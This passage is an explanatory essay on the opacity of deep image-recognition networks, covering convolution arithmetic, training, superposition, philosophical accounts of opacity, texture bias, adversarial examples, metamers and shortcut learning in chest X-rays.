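# The opacity of deep neural networks for image recognition, video and text reading, and how far their behaviour can be explained

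## How the networks compute, and what it means to explain them

A deep neural network for image recognition is a program that turns the pixels of a picture into a label, such as "leopard" or "stop sign". It multiplies and adds numbers in a series of layers, each of which uses the output of the layer before it. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large network has many millions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure sets the weights using images that people have already labelled. Such networks sort photographs, read printed text, name the actions in video clips and grade medical scans.

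A neural network is opaque when there is no human-understandable account of why it behaves as it does, even with full access to its weights. Anyone with a copy of an image network can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, and no single step is hard to follow, but they may still be unable to say why the network labelled a picture "leopard". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how networks are made, since people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The survey is mostly about language models, but the remark applies equally to image networks.

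### One convolution by hand

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a table of brightness values, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture is three such tables, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small tables of weights, known as filters or kernels, over the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

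Here is a patch of picture that is bright on the left and dark on the right (with small numbers, to keep the sums easy), and beside it a 3×3 filter for vertical edges:

```
patch                    filter
9  9  9  1  1  1         1  0  -1
9  9  9  1  1  1         1  0  -1
9  9  9  1  1  1         1  0  -1
9  9  9  1  1  1
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner. Its left column covers three 9s and contributes 27, its middle column contributes nothing, and its right column covers three more 9s and contributes −27. The total is 0. One step to the right, the left column still covers 9s but the right column now covers 1s, so the total is 27 − 3 = 24. The next step gives 24 again, and the last gives 3 − 3 = 0. The filter fits into four positions across and two down, so the output is a smaller table:

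```
0  24  24  0
0  24  24  0
```

The output is large where the brightness drops from left to right and zero where the picture is flat. If the dark half were on the left, each 24 would be −24. A horizontal edge would give 0 everywhere, because the left and right columns of the filter would always cover the same values.

In general, a filter with weights w and a constant b, the bias, gives this output at row i and column j:

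y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)

The sum runs over the rows u and columns v of the filter and over the channels c of the input. A 3×3 filter on a colour picture therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The output table is called a feature map. Researchers call a filter and its map together a unit, or neuron, and the numbers in the map its activations.

Sliding one filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights needed. For a 16×16 greyscale image, a unit with a separate weight for each pixel needs 256 weights, while a 3×3 filter needs nine, however large the image (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The same filter can also detect an edge wherever it appears in the image.

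### From filters to class scores

After each convolution, the network applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. A 24 stays 24 and a −24 becomes 0. Without a step like this, adding layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, and a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger one.

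Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling with a 2×2 window keeps only the largest number in each block of four, which turns the output above into a single row, `24 24`. This loses the exact position of the edge but gives the network some tolerance to small shifts, because a response that moves within one window doesn't change the pooled value.

The next layer repeats this process on the maps from the layer before, and each of its filters combines all of those maps. For instance, a filter in the second layer could add a vertical-edge map to a horizontal-edge map and so respond most strongly to corners. Each layer also widens the receptive field, which is the area of the picture on which one number depends. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* shows that after two layers of 2×2 filters, a single output depends on nine pixels. According to Birchfield, designers double the number of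 filters, as a rule of thumb, each time pooling halves the height and width of the maps. Deep in the network there are hundreds of small maps.

At the end, in the classic design, come fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before. The last of them produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores s into positive numbers that add up to one:

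p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j))

If the scores for "leopard", "jaguar" and "sofa" are 3, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to 84%, 11% and 4%. These look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers given 84% are right 84% of the time.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first outputs are meaningless. For each labelled image, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a leopard and 2.17 if it shows a jaguar.

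The gradient tells the computer how to reduce the loss. Take one weight, raise it by a hair, keep everything else fixed, and see how fast the loss rises or falls. That rate is the slope for this weight, and the gradient is the list of the slopes for all the weights. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Nobody has to nudge millions of weights one by one, because an algorithm called backpropagation gets all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus. (The same pass can give the slope for each pixel instead of each weight, which is where many heat maps begin.)

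*Convolutions for Images* shows gradient descent learning an edge filter. The filter has only two weights, 1 and −1, and marks where neighbouring pixels in a 6×8 image differ. A program receives the image and the correct output, but not the filter, and starts from two random weights. After ten steps, its weights are 1.04 and −0.93.

That toy case is easier than a real one because someone supplied the filter's correct output. In a deep network, the only target is the label for the final output. No one specifies what a filter in the fourth layer should respond to, and the chapter notes that doing so by hand may be impossible with larger filters and several layers. Before machine learning took over image interpretation, people designed filters to have particular properties, according to artint.info's *Convolutional Neural Networks*. Now training sets the filters to whatever values lower the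 loss, and it leaves no record of what any filter is for.

### ImageNet, AlexNet and the vision transformer

The switch from design to learning happened quickly and centred on one contest. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million web images that paid workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. From 2010, an annual challenge used part of it, covering 1,000 categories with roughly 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. In the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count more than fifty institutions among the entrants. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

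In 2012 a convolutional network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on older image descriptors. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes how it was built and trained. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks; a single one reached 18.2%, which would still have won easily. The standard network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and 60 million weights. Two of the seven had a sixth convolutional layer and were first trained on a larger set of images. Training the standard network took five to six days on two graphics cards. It went through the images about 90 times in batches of 128, with a small adjustment to the weights after each batch, making more than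 800,000 rounds of adjustment in all.

Some first-layer filters became detectors of edges and stripes at various angles, and others became blobs of colour. Each of the two graphics cards held half of the filters. In every run, the filters on one card became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other specialised in it. The restricted connections between the cards caused this split, though nobody had specified it.

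The reprint opens with an anecdote about the older attitude. The leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The conference was badly wrong about what would work, but its complaint about the lack of insight has held up better.

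Error rates kept falling, and in 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated for humans from 1,500 of the test images. The paper warns that this does not mean machine vision beats human vision in general. People made some of their errors because they could not tell similar categories apart, such as the 120 dog breeds in the set, or did not know that a category was on the list.

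*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the main rival to the convolutional network, by applying to images a design that was already dominant in language processing. The network cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so that a 224×224 picture becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second, learned list that marks the patch's position. In the attention layers that follow, every patch takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. An extra "class" entry, separate from the patches, collects information in the same way, and the network computes the class scores from it. Almost nothing in this design specifies that neighbouring pixels belong together, so the network has to learn that from data. Trained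 on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, vision transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 300 million images, the largest vision transformer gave the correct label its highest score on 88.55% of ImageNet test images, slightly ahead of the best convolutional networks of the day, and took less computation to train.

Both families are in use in 2026. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) reviews the field and finds that convolutional networks with larger filters and updated training recipes have closed much of the gap with transformers. It also lists hybrids of the two families and state-space models, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Medical researchers still rely on convolution. Of the six widely used networks that *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) chose for grading diabetic eye disease,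 four are convolutional and two are transformers. Hybrids are becoming more common for stroke scans, according to *Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization and Orthogonal-Focal Loss Optimized CNN-ViT* (2026). Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and answer in words, now handle many of the same tasks.

### What there is to explain

Explaining a network can mean different things. The question may be about a single decision, such as why the network labelled a photograph "leopard" and not "jaguar". An answer usually points to parts of the picture, perhaps the spots on the flank. The question may instead be about one component, such as a filter in the third layer. The answer then describes what the filter responds to, and should hold for every picture. The most ambitious request is for the whole mechanism, with the steps that turn pixels into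 a label set out so that a person could follow them from start to finish.

Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. Even if we know that the spots mattered, we may not know whether the network has anything like a spot detector, or how later layers use it. Barez and colleagues make this point about methods that score the inputs, which show which pixels influenced the output but not what the network did with them. Accounts of the internal computation tend to be incomplete. An analysis can identify a real pathway through the network and miss others that do the same job.

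Whatever the target, an explanation is good to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, and lets someone predict what the network will do on new inputs. The hand-made filter above, followed by a ReLU, outputs how much brighter the left column is than the right, or 0 if the left is no brighter. "It detects vertical edges" is a plausible description of this unit, but plausibility is not enough, because the description predicts the wrong output in some cases. The unit outputs 0 for a vertical edge that runs from dark to bright, left to right, and 16 for a diagonal edge with rows 9 9 9, 9 9 1 and 9 1 1.

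Testing an explanation of a network means little unless the inputs are new. Birchfield trained two small networks to tell plus signs from circles, using only images with the shape near the centre. One was convolutional and the other had a separate weight for every pixel. Both scored 100% on the training images, so "it has learned what a plus looks like" seemed an equally good explanation of either. On shapes near the corners, the convolutional network still scored 100%, but the other scored 73.3%. The explanation was true of the convolutional network and mostly false of the other, and further tests on the original images would not have revealed this.

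Faithfulness has to be checked separately, because a rule can predict a network's output well without describing how the network computes it. One such rule is that the network answers "leopard" whenever a person would, which is fairly accurate for a good network on ordinary photographs. Researchers usually test an explanation by switching off the unit or blotting out the region it names, then seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that engages with a network's internals and tests its claims by such interventions.

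Under this test, a person must also be able to use the explanation. A print-out of AlexNet's 60 million weights is perfectly faithful, and a computer can derive every future output from it, but a person could not use it to predict how the network will classify the next photograph without doing all the arithmetic.

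## Why the weights can be read but not understood

AlexNet's 60 million weights are too many for anyone to read. They are also hard to interpret because most of what a trained network represents is spread across many weights, and the effect of any one weight depends on the image being processed.

### More arithmetic than anyone can check

A mid-sized convolutional layer might read 256 maps of 14×14 numbers and produce 256 maps of the same size. Each of its 256 filters is 3×3 and has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, so the layer has about 590,000 weights. It uses each weight at 196 positions, which makes nearly 116 million multiplications for a single picture. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than three and a half years to work through this layer, and a large network has dozens of layers.

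Checking all 116 million of the layer's multiplications would confirm the computer's arithmetic, but it wouldn't show what the layer had detected in the photograph. A shortcut is to find out what each of the layer's 256 units responds to, and then reason from those descriptions. This works only if each unit responds to one kind of feature.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with fifty layers, Dreyer and colleagues found a unit near the output that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clocks and combination locks both have dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to them. A third unit responds to hedge mazes and toy terriers.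 *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these cases as typical of what people find when they inspect single units.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot test of how common the problem is, using 100 random units in a vision model. For each unit, an automated judge was given four generated pictures meant to bring out what the unit responds to, and had to identify the shared concept and score its clarity from 1 to 4. The units averaged 2.24, with a success rate of 28%. Directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few simpler components, did substantially better. Automated judging of synthetic pictures is crude, so the 28% is only a rough guide.

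Polysemanticity seems to increase with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored the units in two successive blocks of layers for polysemanticity, and the median unit in the later block scored higher than three quarters of those in the earlier one. Such scores need careful interpretation, because a unit that helps to recognise two breeds of dog may be responding to something the breeds share. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) therefore counts a unit as polysemantic only if it matters to two classes in measurably different ways.

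Polysemantic units can arise even when a layer has enough units to give each feature its own. A layer with two units and two features, A and B, could store each feature on a separate unit. It could also store A as 0.71 on both units, and B as −0.71 on the first and 0.71 on the second. Each unit then responds to both features, but the layer has lost no information. Multiplying both activations by 0.71 and adding them gives about 1 when A is present and 0 when only B is. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation of this kind to make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature in the rotated layer is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across several units.

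A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units, but evidently not strongly enough. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), random starting weights and noise can also attach several features to the same unit by chance early in training, and gradient descent then reinforces this arrangement. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from polysemantic units alone that a network has more features than units.

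### Three features in two dimensions

Overcrowding does happen, though, and its name is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two neurons, a case small enough to work by hand. Let the features be the presence of red, green and blue, and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

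```
          unit 1    unit 2
red         1         0
green     -0.5       0.87
blue      -0.5      -0.87
```

If only red is present, the two units have activations 1 and 0. If several colours are present, the activations are the sum of those colours' rows. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

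| Present | Units 1 and 2 | Readings for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is present, the readings for the other two are pure interference. They are negative, so the ReLU removes them and the result is exact. When two colours are present, each interferes with the other and halves its reading. When all three are present, the activations cancel, and the layer is in the same state as for a picture with no colour. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the layer can then distinguish the two pictures.

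So the scheme works well when features are rare. If each colour appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, a picture containing red has about a 2% chance of also containing another colour, so the red reading is correct about 98% of the time. If each colour appears in 30% of pictures, the reading is wrong about half the time.

Larger layers have far more room. For d features in m units, with d larger than m and every direction of length 1, some pair of features must overlap by at least

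√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

An overlap of 0 means two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they are identical or exactly opposite. For three features in two units, the formula gives 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is as good as any. For 1,000 features in 512 units, it gives only 0.03.

The units of such a layer cannot be interpreted one at a time. An activation of 0.5 on the first unit could mean red and green together, red and blue together, or red alone at half strength. The usual test of switching a unit off is also hard to interpret. Without the first unit, red disappears, and green and blue each fall to 0.75. Without the second, red is unchanged but green and blue become indistinguishable. Neither result would suggest that the layer stores three colours, although the two units together store them quite well.

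The ReLU that makes this storage workable also makes the effect of a change depend on the rest of the input. If red is present at full strength, adding green at strength 0.2 lowers the red reading by 0.1. If there is no red, the same green leaves the red reading at 0, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0.

In a full convolutional network, the picture determines which units the ReLUs switch off. For any fixed on-off pattern, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a constant. Max pooling adds further choices of the same sort. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns, and three hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe, though most of these may never occur. A correct analysis of the weighted sum for one photograph may fail on the next, because different units are on.

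### Evidence from image classifiers

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), toy networks built by Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in at least some situations. In real image classifiers, the simplest evidence comes from counting. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, observe that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from just 512 numbers, so some of its class directions must overlap. This evidence is limited, because the unavoidable overlap is only the 0.03 calculated above and the count applies only to the last layer. The features in earlier layers can't be counted this way because nobody has a list of them.

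Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of ResNet-18, reasoning that layers with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct. They compared an ordinary version of the network with versions trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong label. The more robust the network was, the smaller the reconstruction error, as one would expect if robust training reduces superposition. But activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap, so the result is only suggestive.

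In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) turned individual units in the last stage of four convolutional classifiers back into pictures. Each picture kept the whole scene rather than a single part, such as an ear or a patch of grass, and the pictures differed in texture, colour and emphasis. Units with positive weights in the class score and units with negative weights both produced pictures of the animal and the background, but the sum of all the pictures was concentrated on the animal. Shu's explanation is that the shared background cancels and the differences remain.

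"Superposition" in Shu's title refers to this shared scene, not to a surplus of features over units. Information seemed to be spread widely across units in one of the four networks. When Shu discarded 90% of the last stage's units and refitted a simple classifier to the rest, accuracy fell by only 0.39 to 1.54 percentage points across four tests. Individual units still differed in what they emphasised. Shu ranked them by how strongly their pictures emphasised the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, then removed 70% of them and tested the network on other Birmans. Removing the units that most emphasised the tail first cut the probability for "Birman" to 0.61, while removing units at random left it at 0.83.

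The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the units' pictures. Shu's method learns to make the pictures add up to the original photograph, which may encourage each one to resemble the whole scene. The pictures became more concentrated when Shu added a penalty that favoured sparse ones. The background also did not cancel out in the one vision transformer that Shu tested.

### What changes between training runs

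Training the same network twice on the same images, from different random starting weights, produces two sets of weights that look quite different. Some of the difference is only in the order of the units, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Other differences arise during training, because an image changes the weights most when the network gets it badly wrong, and which images those are depends on the starting weights and on everything the network has processed since.

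Some patterns recur each time a network is trained. AlexNet's filters split into colour and non-colour groups in every run. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, with a narrow layer added before the class scores, and repeated each training run five times. The pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. "Cat", for example, tended to end up relatively close to "dog".

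The training data seem to be responsible. When toy networks had to fit six classes into two dimensions, the correlation between runs averaged 0.18 if the inputs for different classes were independent and 0.92 if neighbouring classes tended to occur together. These correlations measure only the angles between classes, not which units represent them. A description of how a network arranges cats and dogs may therefore still apply after retraining, but a description of unit 1929 almost certainly won't.

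### Where philosophers locate the opacity

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* separates three things that even a skilled user may not know about a program. Functional opacity is not knowing which rules turn the input into the output. Structural opacity is not knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run opacity is not knowing what happened in one run, with particular data on a particular machine, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a balloon-borne telescope. Any of these can occur without the others. Creel accepts that a person could trace every unit's response to a new image in a small enough network and predict the label. In Creel's terms, the network would still lack functional transparency, because that person couldn't say why the image received that label or how much each unit contributed.

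The philosopher Anders Søgaard asks which properties of deep networks make them opaque. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data produced its weights. The candidates are size, continuous values, nonlinearity, internal parts with no defined meaning, and training on small batches in random order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions).

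Size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, since nobody can follow a decision tree with a million questions. Nonlinearity is not enough, because small trees are already nonlinear, and two ReLU-like steps in a row are still easy to follow. Parts that represent combinations of inputs are not enough either. Mass, for example, is volume times density, and a rule about mass is easy to understand. Training-opacity has a different cause. Each weight in a network is the product of thousands of small adjustments whose order nobody recorded, so even a network with two weights is training-opaque. A large decision tree usually isn't, because the usual training methods produce the same tree whatever the order of the data. So for each kind of opacity, just one of the five properties is sufficient. Søgaard conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, but acknowledges having no proof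 that size is the only cause.

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. For Boge, the first is the familiar opacity of any computation too complex to follow, including large simulations, while the second is peculiar to deep learning. Scientists build a climate simulation from their concepts of the atmosphere, but nobody assigns a meaning to a network's weights.

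Boge argues that the two kinds of opacity are distinct because researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. Chang and colleagues, who worked on particle collisions, removed the information about one physical quantity from the data and measured how far a network's performance fell. This showed them what the network relied on, but not how it had learned to rely on it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied the learning process instead, by tracking how much information each layer carried about the input and the label during training. Their method did not depend on what the data represented.

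Søgaard, Creel and Boge disagree about how far size explains why networks are opaque. Søgaard thinks size alone makes a network opaque. Creel agrees that size makes checking impractical, but holds that there is a second source of opacity, because someone who could check every step might still not understand how the steps combine. Boge thinks complexity can't account for what is special about networks, because simulations share it. Søgaard doubts that networks are special, since other learning methods, such as large combinations of simpler models, are opaque in the same way.

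Size alone is not quite enough to make a model hard to understand. A unit that averages a million pixels has a million equal weights, but it can be explained in one line. People get lost when a model is large and has no short summary, and Søgaard's argument does rely on problems of that kind. The argument about meaning is weaker. Mass is easy to reason with because physics had already named and studied it, while no science has a name for what lipstick and wild boars have in common.

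The three-colour example partly supports both sides. Anyone who knows what the directions stand for can follow the whole example, including the superposition, which favours Søgaard. Someone with only the six weights and a list of activations would have no reason to look for three features in two numbers. In a network this small, they could find the three features by trying every combination of inputs, but nobody can do that with photographs.

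The disagreement affects what researchers should try next. If size is the whole problem, a much smaller network that behaves the same way would solve it. Søgaard notes that researchers can often delete 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of accuracy, but for AlexNet that would still leave three million. If Creel and Boge are right, shrinking the network won't be enough, because someone still has to work out what the remaining parts represent and how they combine.

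## Patterns that networks use and people do not notice

Even if someone could isolate every feature in an image network, each feature would still need a description. "Spots on the flank" works as a description only because people can recognise spots. But training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people overlook or can't see.

### Texture, shape and small details

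Convolutional networks were usually thought to combine edges into parts and parts into objects, and so to recognise a cat by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of visual noise that limited further processing in the brain.

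When people saw images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, they named the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

Classifying ImageNet images doesn't require much knowledge of shape. A network restricted to windows of 9×9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, had the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images the small-window network scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and 81% of its shape-or-texture answers on the conflict images matched the shape. Since the network's design hadn't changed, the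 preference for texture came largely from the training images.

Later work found problems with the conflict test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted images did.

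The score can also mislead because it is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a replacement test from separate images of nearly pure shape and nearly pure texture, and scored networks by how highly each network ranked the correct label among all the available labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference.

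Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They cut pictures into tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each observer kept. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| Observer | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
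|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

When an image is cut into tiles and the tiles are shuffled, each tile keeps its texture, so a network that used only texture should still recognise the image. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the tiles were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depended on local shape, meaning small contours and parts. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which may account for some of the loss.

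The term "texture bias" now looks too simple, but older networks did depend on small-scale detail much more than people do. The balance between cues also varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks of the same design relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical images. People can at least see and name these cues once somebody points them out.

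### Changes too small to see

Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use patterns people can't see. A 224×224 colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, and backpropagation computes how a small change in each would affect a class score. A program can therefore work out whether raising or lowering each number would favour a wrong label.

Suppose every slope is 0.00001 in size, some positive and some negative. Moving each number by 4 brightness levels out of 255, always in the helpful direction, raises the score by 150,528 × 4 × 0.00001, or about 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by less than 0.02. In the earlier example, where "leopard", "jaguar" and "sofa" scored 3, 1 and 0, a gain of 6 would lift "sofa" from 4% to 95%. To a person the picture would look much the same. (Real slopes differ from pixel to pixel and change along the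 way, so programs usually take several small steps.)

Why would a network be so sensitive to changes like these? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the changes alter faint patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature f as a function that gives each image x a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and δ is any change small enough to be allowed:

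useful: the average of y · f(x) is above 0

robust: the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) is above 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to each image can cancel or reverse the prediction.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues used the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a class at random, altered the image almost imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these altered pictures, then tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the ordinary way and 10% for guessing.

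A stricter version gave all the images in a class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% of normal photographs right, so it must have learned something about real cats from the tiny changes.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on features people do not notice, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works. A method that adjusts its explanations until they make sense to people would hide some of what the network uses.

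*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes that these features are so alien, proposing that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people could name more of them than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It denies that they are real features in this sense.

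Some adversarial examples may involve no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. Interference between overlapping features, as in the three-colour example, could produce such blind spots. But blind spots alone can't explain the relabelling experiment, because a new network could not learn anything about real cats from a quirk of another network's weights. Useful patterns and blind spots probably both cause adversarial examples, and we can't tell from a single example which of them produced it.

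Newer networks still have this weakness. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports attacks that replace what a vision-language model perceives with something the attacker chose, using changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255.

### Images that match only for the network

An adversarial example looks unchanged to a person but changes the network's output. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, instead made images called model metamers, which look different to a person but produce nearly the same activations in the network. They recorded a layer's activations for a natural photograph, then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a random noise image, with the network's weights fixed, until the activations nearly matched. All the later layers depend on the matched one,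 so their activations are also nearly the same for both images, and the network gives both the same label.

People sorted the metamers of ten image networks into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early layers, but for the last layers their accuracy fell almost to the level of chance, which is about 6%. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave a similar result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

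Metamers show that a late layer can respond to an image in which a person would see no cat exactly as it responds to a picture of a cat. Describing the layer as representing the cat may therefore predict its response to photographs well and still be wrong about what produces that response. Metamers don't show which patterns a network relies on in ordinary photographs, because a camera would never produce such images.

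Some of the mismatch between networks and people is specific to each network. Metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too, which would be unexpected if all networks relied on the same patterns that people miss. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers from the late layers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but that metamers made to match several networks at once could look natural. The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found images that late layers treated as equivalent to a photograph and that were much easier to recognise than metamers, although they differed more from the photograph. A layer evidently treats a great many images as the same, only some of which look like noise.

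### Shortcuts in medical images

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. For example, people with enlarged hearts are more likely to have pacemakers, so a network can use a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. This shortcut would fail on patients who have one without the other.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, looked for shortcuts by covering the organ that doctors examine. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and trained a convolutional network to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. In one version, they blacked out a rectangle containing both lungs in the training and test images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient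 without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

The AUC was still at least 0.74 for every condition when the lungs were covered. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam did worse, with AUCs of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better when shown everything except the lungs than when shown only the lungs. Some of the remaining information was legitimate, because the heart was still visible. But a radiology resident who examined pictures with the lungs removed found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease.

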